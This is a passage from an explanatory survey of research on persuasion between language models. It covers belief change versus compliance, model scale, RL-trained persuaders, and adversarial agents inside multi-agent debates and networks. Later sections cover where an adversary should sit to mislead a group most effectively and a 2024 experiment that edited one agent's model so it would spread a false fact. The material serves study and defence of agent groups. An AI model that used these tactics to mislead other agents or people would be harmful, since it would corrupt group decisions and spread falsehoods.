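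The finding on emotion is based on only about 60 of the 6,032 replies, the ones that relied on emotion alone, but it agrees with DuET-PD, where emotional appeals were the weakest. The finding on credibility is based on more than 900 replies that combined all three appeals, though those replies may have differed in other ways, such as length. It also agrees with the effect of the expert label. An adversary would probably persuade models more effectively by inventing credentials than by appealing to emotion.

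The comparison is still indirect, because the posters held their opinions and gave their own reasons for them, whereas the models were playing a role based on a written post. The models also judged whether a reply had changed their character's mind, which is a little different from being persuaded themselves.

### A changed answer and a changed belief

In all of these experiments, a listener counts as persuaded if its answer changes, even if its belief doesn't. A person may say "fine, you're right" just to end an argument, and a model trained to be agreeable may similarly give the answer that seems expected. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model should normally return to its original answer in a new conversation without the persuader's messages.

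Researchers try to tell whether a model has been persuaded or is only being polite by asking it the question again separately. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, the program did this after every message and left the exchange out of the conversation so that it wouldn't influence the next round. This check can reveal when a model rejects a claim in its reply but then gives the persuader's answer. But because the check still comes after the persuader's messages, it can't show whether the model believes that answer or is only complying.

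A model that has really changed its belief should give the new answer however the question is worded. When Ju and colleagues rephrased their questions in the 2025 experiment, persuasion became less successful with every model. At least some of the listeners that had placed Eugen Roth in Paris had apparently learned only how to answer one wording of the question. All eight ChangeMyView models also became harder to persuade when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini's wrongly accepted replies fell from 37.6% of its judgements to 8.6%.

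Asking a model how confident it is can also change how well it resists persuasion. Huang and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. They expected this to increase resistance, because stating an attitude can do so in people. Instead, average resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, although Mistral's rose by 36 points with the original messages on general knowledge. Confidence ratings tended to fall before a model was persuaded, so they may still be useful as a warning.

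Conversely, a listener can lose confidence without changing its answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj examined the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", using the log-odds of an answer with probability p:

> log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

When nine other models supposedly gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the log-odds shifted towards that answer by 3.70 on average. When nine experts supposedly gave it, the shift was 7.97. Suppose a model begins 99.9% sure of the right answer, which is a log-odds of 6.91. The first shift would leave it 96% sure, so its answer would stay the same, but the second would leave it only 26% sure and flip its answer. An experiment that counts only flips would record no effect from the nine models, although one more message might now be enough to change the answer. Even these probabilities don't directly measure what the model believes,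 because they describe the next word it will write.

Bilgin and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty by writing beliefs into the prompt. In their scheme, an argument changes the strength of a belief in proportion to the agent's open-mindedness, a number between 0 and 1:

> new strength = old strength + open-mindedness × force of the argument

The prompt sets an agent's open-mindedness on a scale of 1 to 5. The model then reads the debate and outputs a new strength for its belief, rather than the program calculating one. Agents at higher levels changed their positions more often, whether the new position was better or worse. An instruction to be open-minded therefore makes an agent easier to mislead as well as to correct.

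Persuaders were also more effective when their own belief box contained the position they were defending. Carro and colleagues found the same effect with beliefs that models already held. In this study, however, the researchers assigned the beliefs, so the persuaders may simply have been following more consistent instructions. Listeners may likewise have treated a belief strength of 5 in the prompt as an instruction to act convinced, and an agent that lowered it to 2 may still have been playing that role.

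## Whether stronger models persuade weaker ones

When a large model changes a small model's answer, either the large one is good at persuading or the small one is easy to persuade. To find out which, researchers can pair one listener with persuaders of different sizes, or one persuader with listeners of different sizes. They can also keep both sizes fixed and train the persuader. The results of these experiments differ, though people often cite all of them as evidence about "stronger" models.

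### Larger persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their test on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. A sender wants a receiver to take a certain action, and decides in advance on a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly, so the sender can't shift those beliefs on average:

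> average belief after the message = belief before the message

The sender can still gain by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and endorses claims it considers at least 50% likely. If the sender always reveals the truth, the listener endorses the claim 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the sender announces "true" whenever the claim is true and in three-sevenths of the cases where it is false. It makes that announcement 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, so the listener endorses the claim 60% of the time.

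In Cheng and You's experiments, language models play both roles. The listener rates its support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the measure is the change in that rating:

> persuasion gain = rating after the conversation − rating before it

The 475 claims came from online debates and other collections of arguments about matters of opinion. The listener was always Llama-3.1-8B. These are the average gains after one message and after three rounds of conversation:

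| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

A single message had little effect, but over three rounds DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener by about a fifth of the scale. The larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which may be why their advantage grew in longer conversations.

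Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness improves with size, but their results don't show that size is why some models persuade much better than others. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two Llama models, and the one with nearly nine times as many parameters gained only 0.02 points more over three rounds. The most persuasive models differ from the rest in developer and training as well as size. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained to reason at length.

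*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found even less of an advantage for large persuaders. The researchers asked seven open models whether a text was sarcastic, whether its sentiment was positive, and whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes. Two models answered separately, and where they disagreed, one of them (the listener) read the answer and explanation of the other (the persuader) and then answered again. The influence score is the average rise in the probability that the listener gives the persuader's answer. It runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, for a listener that always switches.

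Within each family, the larger model had the higher average score as a persuader. But that advantage came mostly from pairs where a model was persuading a copy of itself, and two copies could disagree only about texts on which the model was already inconsistent. The advantage disappeared when the two models were different. The smaller Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the larger ones, though the smaller Qwen had little success against the larger Qwen.

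A smaller model can also persuade a larger one by writing better explanations. On the sarcasm task, gpt-oss-20B had an influence score of 0.58 against Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 0.11 in return. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the texts, so that each model read the other's answer and explanation as its own, the scores changed to 0.43 and 0.39. Both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20B had written, regardless of which model seemed to have written it.

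### Larger listeners

Changing the listener can matter as much as changing the persuader. Cheng and You tried several persuaders on three listeners of similar size, with these average gains over three rounds:

| Persuader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained to persuade | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.81 |

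The untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. DeepSeek-R1's lead over the small model was much larger with Llama than with the other two listeners, so how much better a strong persuader looks depends largely on the listener. Mistral shifted by 1.21 points after one message from the untrained model, which suggests that almost any argument can sway it.

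These three listeners have 7 or 8 billion parameters each, so the differences between them must come from something other than size. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared four sizes of one family, Qwen1.5-Chat, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One model played a character arguing for or against a propaganda claim, for example about the war in Ukraine. Another played a sceptic and answered five differently worded questions about the claim before and after reading the argument. Roy compared the two sets of answers, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

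> JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and grows with the size of the change.

When the Qwen models argued with one another, the listener's size mattered far more than the persuader's. The 7B listener changed its answers most, while the 14B listener hardly changed its answers, whichever model was arguing. Larger persuaders were little more effective than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Across all nine models in the thesis, persuaders' average scores differed by only about a quarter, but the most persuadable listener scored about six times as high as the most resistant one.

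Four models from one family are too few to establish that listeners become resistant somewhere between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and that family, Qwen1.5, dates from early 2024. With persuaders from every family included, the 1.8B model was more resistant than the 14B one. The divergence also doesn't capture the direction of a change, so a listener that becomes more opposed to a claim scores the same as one that becomes more supportive by the same amount. Laustsen and colleagues recorded these backfires separately and found them in about 7–15% of exchanges, depending on the task.

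Other comparisons of listeners have had mixed results. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had seven models persuade one another in pairs and found that weaker models were easier to persuade, while a model's ability made less difference to how well it persuaded. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest listener, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes right after the first message. But in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), where 14 models graded answers that contained persuasive language, larger models were not always harder to sway. The language inflated GPT-4o's grades more often than GPT-4o-mini's, and Llama 3.1 70B's more often than the 8B version's. Very small models may well be easy to persuade, but among larger models, size is a poor guide to how well a model resists persuasion.

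### Small persuaders with training

Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a small persuader on about 2,700 examples, with Llama-3.1-8B as the listener. Training nearly doubled the persuader's gain with that listener, from 0.21 to 0.38, but an untrained 8B model achieved 0.42. The trained persuader also improved with Mistral, where it came close to DeepSeek-R1, but it improved only slightly with Qwen.

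A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which messages helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore rewarded their persuader after every turn, using an estimate of the listener's belief. Once the listener has replied, the program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the listener is becoming more open to the proposal. The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model:

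> belief = average over the three questions of (probability of "yes" − probability of "no")

> reward for the turn = (belief after the turn − belief before it) ÷ 2

If belief rises from −0.4 to 0.2, for example, the reward is 0.3. The program discards the copy, so the questions never appear in the real conversation. When the conversation ends, the persuader gains 3 points for full acceptance or 1 for conditional acceptance. It loses 1 point if the listener is undecided or 3 if the listener refuses. Another model adjusts this score by up to 2 points based on the quality of the strategy.

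The persuader was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the listener was a 14-billion-parameter one playing a character with hidden reasons to resist. In 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same small model reached 35.8% when trained only on the rewards at the end.

When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight of the belief reward, full acceptance fell to 30.0%, even though the persuader raised the listener's measured belief just as much. It had learned to make the listener receptive without getting a decision. The successful version usually began by asking about the listener's concerns, then moved to concrete plans and requests for commitment.

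The trained persuader also worked on models it had never practised against. On half of the scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time. Both rates were higher than those of the untrained persuaders it was compared with. A small model trained on a different listener can therefore persuade commercial models. But these conversations were about decisions in areas such as health care and personal finance, and the listeners followed written rules on when to accept. Ju and colleagues' insider is better evidence that a small model can spread a falsehood, because it had 4 billion parameters and misled listeners with 9 billion.

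### Persuading people

Experiments with people give a clearer estimate of the effect of model scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. They measured each model's effect as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people it had tried to persuade and a control group. The effect grew by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model scale, measured by the computation used in initial training. Among models the researchers had given the same later training, it grew by 1.83 points.

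Later training could matter more than scale. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), which were probably both much larger. In a direct comparison, it was 3.50 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, achieving the same gain through scale would take about 160 times as much computation.

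The researchers also used Best-of-N, with at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. As with model listeners, optimising a small persuader did more than a moderate increase in size would have.

The two kinds of listener are not interchangeable, though. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested persuaders on three simulated people, two played by language models and one built as a network of linked probabilities. The persuaders' ranking changed with the simulation, and trivial arguments shifted the beliefs of both language models but not those of the probability network. Cheng and You had 45 people check transcripts of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, who found its changes of opinion broadly reasonable, but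 this covered only one listener and one persuader.

### Why the abilities come apart

Persuading someone of the right answer takes more than knowing it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.30 points per claim. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Resistance depends on how a model weighs its own answer against another model's. Gemma-3-27B gave consistent answers on about 98% of the sarcasm texts when it worked alone, but it was the most easily influenced model in the study by Laustsen and colleagues, with an average score of 0.89. The most resistant model, gpt-oss-20B, scored only 0.28, although it is a similar size and was far less consistent on its own. Changing the prompt can also make a model easier to influence. When the researchers stopped showing Qwen2.5-72B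 its own earlier answer, Llama-3.3-70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76.

A model that is good at persuading isn't necessarily good at resisting persuasion. Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, in *AREG* (2026), ran a tournament in which one model tried to talk another into handing over money. Models' ratings as persuaders and as listeners correlated at only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Listeners generally had the advantage, and those that asked for verification did better than those that just refused.

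A model capable of persuading others may also be unwilling to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. The test counts only attempts to persuade. According to an earlier account of the method, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, simulated listeners are too unreliable to measure success, and testing such arguments on people would be unethical.

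### Developers' own tests

AI developers have sometimes used one model to test another's persuasiveness. In the MakeMeSay test, a model tries to get its conversation partner to say a secret codeword. According to TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023 and OpenAI adapted it in 2024 for its o1 models. The UK AI Security Institute, which has published its own version of the test, cites OpenAI's results as 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for both o1 and the smaller o1-mini. The partner can say the codeword without accepting any claim, so the test measures conversational trickery more than argument.

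Those models are now about two years old. Developers publish system cards, which report on testing and safety, with most major releases, but the 2026 cards do not seem to include a comparable test between models. It is therefore unknown how well the newest frontier models would persuade one another, or how easily a small trained persuader could mislead them.

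## Whether more agents, different connections or mixed models protect a group

The designer of a group can decide how many agents to include, which of them read each other's messages, and whether they all run on the same model, but can't control how persuasive an adversary will be. An equation from sociology helps show when extra agents or different connections should make a group safer.

### A model of stubborn opinions

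The sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model of social influence in 1990. It treats an opinion as a number, which here can be the probability that an agent gives to the adversary's answer. In each round, an agent combines its neighbours' current opinions with the opinion it started with:

> next opinion = λ × weighted average of the neighbours' opinions + (1 − λ) × the agent's own first opinion

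An agent with λ = 0 never moves from its first opinion, and an agent with λ = 1 has no attachment to it.

Suppose that three honest agents start at 0 and a committed adversary stays at 1. Each honest agent gives equal weight to the other three agents. The honest agents are identical, so they always share the same opinion, x. If λ = 0.8, x rises to 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27 after one round and 0.41 after two. It stops rising when the equation returns the same value:

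> x = λ × (1/3 + 2/3 × x), so x = λ ÷ (3 − 2λ)

The honest agents settle at 1 if λ = 1, at 0.57 if λ = 0.8 and at 0.25 if λ = 0.5. On a question with two options, agents at 0.57 would switch to the adversary's answer and agents at 0.25 would keep their own, with the tipping point at λ = 0.75. The calculation doesn't depend on which agent is right, so agents with a low λ would also resist a single agent that had the correct answer.

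Adding honest agents helps in this model only if λ is below 1 and the adversary's share of each listener's attention shrinks as the group grows. With equal weights and λ = 0.8, seven honest agents settle at 0.36, while three settle at 0.57. If λ = 1, the honest agents all end at 1 regardless of their number, and adding more only delays this. If the adversary is persuasive enough to keep a third of every listener's attention, the honest agents still settle at 0.57 with λ = 0.8, whatever the size of the group.

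The adversary's influence also depends on its position in the network. In a star network, one agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which read only the hub's messages. With four agents and λ = 0.8, an adversary at the hub brings the three leaves to 0.8, while an adversary at a leaf brings the honest hub to 0.47 and the two honest leaves to 0.37. Both of these last values are below the 0.57 that honest agents reach when every agent reads every other.

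### Does the model fit language models?

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested these predictions on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of four to eight agents spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense or about which software tool suited a request. In each round, every agent wrote a message and stated a probability for each option. The agents never saw the equation. The researchers fitted it to the stated probabilities afterwards, adding a parameter for how closely an agent sticks to its latest opinion.

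Abedini and colleagues measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an equation that does no better than always guessing the average. Over all ten rounds, R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982, depending on the model and the type of question. When they fitted the equation only up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, which makes these last rounds easier to predict. Still, the equation describes the discussions well, except perhaps those of Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which had the worst fit throughout.

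As predicted, the adversary's success depended on its position in the network. In groups of six, the researchers gave one agent a wrong answer to defend and counted how often honest agents that started out right ended up wrong. They used only questions that all the honest agents got right without an adversary. The adversary succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star, 33% when every agent read every other agent, and 24% from a leaf. Star networks are common in practice, since any system in which one agent hands out work and collects the results is a star. Abedini and colleagues cite NetSafe, a 2024 study by Yu and others that had already examined how misinformation spreads through such networks.

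An adversarial hub has an advantage because every message to the leaves passes through it and the leaves can't see one another's disagreements. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered the adversary's success, but helped least when the adversary was the hub. In the first debate attacks, larger groups were also more accurate, but they still lost accuracy from round to round.

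The choice of model mattered about as much as the adversary's position. When the honest agents were moderately stubborn, the adversary's success rate, averaged over the three positions, ranged from 9% with GPT-OSS-120B to 49% with Ministral-3-14B. Prompts that made the honest agents more persuasive usually helped, especially when combined with prompts that made them more stubborn, but they barely helped Ministral. The equation also implies that honest agents would be safer if they gave the adversary less weight, provided it can be identified.

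### How many committed agents it takes

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, even one committed agent has some effect, so there is no threshold number. Studies of social conventions, however, suggest that a group often abandons its convention only when the share of committed agents exceeds a threshold, called the critical mass.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game to test whether added agents could change a group's convention. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, such as Q or M, without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists the results of its last few turns. After the whole group had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always chose the other name.

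In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the critical mass ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3 70B (one agent out of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B (16 out of 24, a majority). In an experiment with people that they cite, it was about 25%.

Much of this variation comes from the models' preferences. Groups that start with no convention settle on one of the two names more often than the other, even when a single agent asked alone shows no preference. It takes fewer committed agents to move a group towards the name it favours than away from it. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. The single agent that overturned a convention was therefore pushing the group towards the name it already favoured.

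The naming game is also a poor test of persuasion. Agents don't argue for their choices, neither name is correct, and an agent that keeps failing to match its partners has a good reason to switch. An honest agent working on a maths problem has no such reason to adopt a wrong answer.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the points. Their program repeatedly picked one of 50 agents, told it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked which one it supported. The answers of nine models on 100 pairs of opinions mostly followed one formula:

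> probability of choosing the first opinion = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. When 95% of the group supports the second, an agent chooses the first only about 4% of the time. A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split.

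De Marzo and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", although they define it by the group's own tendency, not by whether an opinion is right or harmful. With Gemma 3 27B, it was possible for more than 60% of the pairs. In one experiment, on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, adding 35 stubborn agents to the group of 50 changed its opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. In another, on renewable energy, even adding 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

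The paper's abstract says that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can cause a lasting shift, but 35 stubborn agents make up 41% of a population of 85. One persuader among 50 agents could cause such a shift only if the group were already very close to its tipping point.

### Two studies that seem to disagree about connections

Two papers from October 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about network topology, the pattern of who communicates with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game on networks of up to 100,000 agents. Querying a model at every turn would have been too expensive, so they used tables showing how likely each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, is to choose each word after any recent history.

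One study measured critical mass in populations of 10,000 agents as the smallest share of committed agents that overturned a convention in at least half of 200 runs. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. In a network with more even connections, the medians for the same three placements were 6%, 13% and 15%. Placing committed agents at hubs was not less effective than placing them at random in any condition.

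The network's structure had a less consistent effect. When committed agents were placed at random, they had to make up 16.6% of the population to overturn the convention that GPT-4o groups favour if everyone could meet everyone, but only 12.2% if each agent had four fixed neighbours. With Llama, the same change raised the share needed from 23.7% to 30.7%. Moving a group towards the convention it favours again took few committed agents. In Llama groups, between 1 and 32 out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the disfavoured convention for six of nine word pairs.

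In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) studied beliefs about facts instead of conventions. He told each of eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) that it had already given a claim a certain probability, showed it a peer's probability, and measured its new one. He compared the results with classical averaging, in which an agent moves part of the way towards its neighbour. Between 5% and 24% of the updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer, which averaging can't explain.

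Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. He also ran groups of 12 real agents. Changing their connections altered their final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model altered it by up to 82. Without any adversary, groups running on Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving false claims a 73% probability on average, compared with 14% for Llama-3.1-8B.

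In the large simulations, up to 10% of the agents were committed, meaning their belief in the claim was fixed at 95%. They moved the average belief by no more than 15 points, but they often prevented agreement. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents divide a population rather than win it over.

The studies gave their agents very different tasks:

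| Study | Task | What an agent learns from others | Committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Answer a question correctly | Neighbours' answers and reasons | One in a group of 4–8 |
| Ashery and colleagues; Passaro and colleagues | Match a partner's word | Results of its own recent turns | As many as it takes |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Choose between two opinions | Every other agent's current opinion | As many as it takes, later removed |
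| Dhayalkar | Estimate whether a claim is true | One neighbour's stated probability | At most 10% |

Both October papers find that the network rarely decides the outcome when no agents are committed. In the naming game, 42 combinations of model and word pair always reached consensus, and in 40 of them the same word usually won on every network. The large differences that Passaro and colleagues found come from where the committed agents are placed. Dhayalkar's simulations didn't vary this, which explains much of the disagreement.

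He also used too few committed agents to settle whether a minority can capture a group. They made up at most 10% of a group, below the 16% that randomly placed agents typically needed in the naming game, so either study would lead us to expect most such groups to resist capture.

The loss of consensus may be partly due to how Dhayalkar measured consensus. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of the final beliefs was below 0.12. If that calculation included the committed agents, the other 90% could agree perfectly on any probability below 55% and the run would still count as a failure. This can't explain every case, but it makes "fragmentation" a less certain description.

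His results raise a problem for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, though he didn't test it. An agent whose first opinion is 60% and whose only neighbour is at 80% can't fall to 50% under any value of λ. But his models were small and received little more than a number, while the models Abedini and colleagues tested were mostly larger and received full arguments. The equation is probably a reasonable guide for larger models in short discussions, and a poor one for small models whose opinions drift on their own.

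The experiment with groups of six is still the most relevant evidence on a single persuader, because its agents exchanged arguments about questions with correct answers. Moving the adversary from a leaf to the hub in that experiment nearly tripled its success.

### Adding a different model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so including an agent that runs on a different model could help a group correct itself. It could also expose the group to an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues measured both effects in five-round debates among three agents.

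In the main experiment, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B worked on 262 difficult maths problems. The researchers then replaced one copy with an outsider, gpt-oss-120b, which was either honest or instructed to defend a wrong answer. The table covers only the Llama agents. Its middle columns show harmful changes and corrections at the first revision as a share of all opportunities to change an answer.

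| Group | Harmful-revision rate | Harmful changes | Corrections | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 89% | 11.0% | 1.3% | 42% |
| With an honest outsider | 35% | 14.8% | 27.3% | 71% |
| With an adversarial outsider | 90% | 39.8% | 4.4% | 22% |

The honest outsider hardly changed the number of harmful revisions, but it lowered their rate by prompting many more corrections. The adversarial outsider more than tripled the number of harmful revisions and halved the final accuracy, even though the rates were nearly the same (89% and 90%).

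The effects were smaller with GPT-4.1 agents, where the harmful-revision rate was 74% in the uniform group, 59% with an honest outsider and 76% with an adversarial one. They were also smaller with very small models on grade-school arithmetic, where the corresponding rates were 84%, 75% and 87%.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested whether an honest agent running a different model could protect a group that contained an adversary. In a group of two honest Llama agents and an adversarial one, the flip rate was 31%, compared with 14% when all three were honest. Replacing one of the honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered the rate to 6%. The flip rate also fell with GPT-4.1, from 9.1% to 5.4% on the maths problems and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science questions.

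Some of the drop in the flip rate from 31% to 6% is due to what the researchers counted, because the outsider replaced a Llama agent and then counted as one of the two honest agents. If the two Llama agents had lost correct answers independently, each would have lost about 17%, since 1 − 0.83² is roughly 0.31. An outsider that never changed a correct answer could therefore have lowered the flip rate to about 17% without helping the other honest agent. The drop to 6% suggests that it also helped the remaining Llama agent. That may be because gpt-oss-120b was better at maths rather than because it was a different model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

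### The break-even probability

Someone deciding whether to admit an outsider may not know if it is honest. If it is adversarial with probability q, admitting it has no effect on average when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

> (1 − q) × gain from an honest outsider = q × loss from an adversarial one

> break-even q = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

In the main experiment, an honest outsider lowered the harmful-revision rate by 53.9 percentage points, and an adversarial one raised it by 0.9. Taken literally, these figures mean that admitting an outsider is worthwhile unless the probability that it is adversarial exceeds about 98% (53.9 ÷ 54.8).

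That conclusion depends on a measure that barely registers the adversary's damage. The same calculation with the honest agents' final accuracy gives different results:

| Group | Break-even from harmful-revision rate | Break-even from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, maths | 88% | 96% |
| Very small models, arithmetic | 77% | 34% |

Even these figures leave out the adversary's own vote, and counting it would lower them further in a group that decides by majority. Nilayam and colleagues add that the acceptable risk is lower for anyone who considers a new error worse than a missed correction. The calculation also treats the outsider's honesty as random, which is unrealistic if an attacker can choose the model that joins.

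The adversary's strength also matters. With GPT-4.1, the researchers varied the adversary's message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the flip rate ranged from 5.4% to 10.0% with no consistent pattern. But having an adversary at all barely raised the flip rate of these groups, from 8.7% to 9.1%. None of these adversaries was trained to persuade. One that was, like the insider that Ju and colleagues trained, would probably cause a greater loss and so lower the break-even probability.

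## How false claims spread and persist in agent communities

Most experiments on persuasion in groups end when the group gives its answer. But agents that work on a project for days keep notes, summaries and transcripts for other agents to read later, so a false claim can outlast the conversation in which a persuader made it.

### How a claim loses its source

Suppose an agent in a software team falsely writes that the company has moved its sales data to a new server. A second agent writes a program to read from the new server, and a third reports that the program is ready. A fourth summarises the day's work in a shared memory: "Sales data is on the new server. Import program finished." A week later, a new agent looks up where the data is and finds this note.

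If the agent retrieves the note, the text appears in its prompt as background, with no named author whose reliability it could question. The agent may also find the claim in the program, the progress report and the summary, with no sign that all three rely on one message. These copies look like independent agreement even though they add no evidence.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count a claim as adopted if an agent's output states it or depends on it. The program in the example depends on the claim that the data has moved but doesn't state it, so a search for the original sentence would miss this case. Agents also change the wording when they restate a claim, which makes it harder to trace a mistake in the final result back to the first message.

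Their model of this process gives each agent a probability of holding the claim. In each round, an agent that doesn't hold it has a probability β of adopting it from each holder whose messages it reads. An agent that does hold it drops it with probability δ:

> chance of adopting from k holders = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

> next probability = (1 − δ) × current probability + (1 − current probability) × chance of adopting

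For groups in which the agents message one another freely, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. This means that an agent reading messages from one holder has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in a given round. The chance rises to 60% with two holders and 84% with four. The formula treats every holder as a separate influence, even if they all got the claim from the same agent. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it.

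### Manipulated knowledge in 2024

An early experiment tested whether a false fact could spread without any instruction to lie. Ju, Wang and colleagues (*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, 2024) altered one agent's model before it joined a group. They first trained the model to prefer detailed answers with supporting evidence, even if the evidence was invented, and then changed a fact stored in it. The altered agent was given the same kind of harmless instructions as the others. Normally, five agents discussed the fact in a shared chatroom for three rounds.

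Some of the false facts were ordinary errors, called counterfactual, such as the claim that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. Others were toxic, such as the claim that he is a beggar. In a preliminary test without a group, Ju and colleagues gave a model either the bare claim or the claim with evidence that the same model had made up. The table shows how often the model then gave the false answer on one of their two sets of facts.

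| Model | Counterfactual, bare claim | Counterfactual, with evidence | Toxic, bare claim | Toxic, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7% | 87.1% | 27.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.7% | 90.6% | 50.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.0% | 96.7% | 88.1% | 95.2% |

All three models accepted toxic claims less often than counterfactual ones. Adding evidence raised acceptance most for Vicuna and made little difference for Gemma, which accepted nearly everything. On the other set of facts, evidence slightly lowered Llama's acceptance. These high rates can partly reflect facts a model never knew. Without any claim in the prompt, Vicuna gave the true answer only 50.5% of the time, so it probably didn't know many of the facts that the false claims contradicted.

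As the chatroom conversation went on, the honest agents became more likely to state the false claim. Toxic claims spread slightly less than counterfactual ones, but their influence also grew over time.

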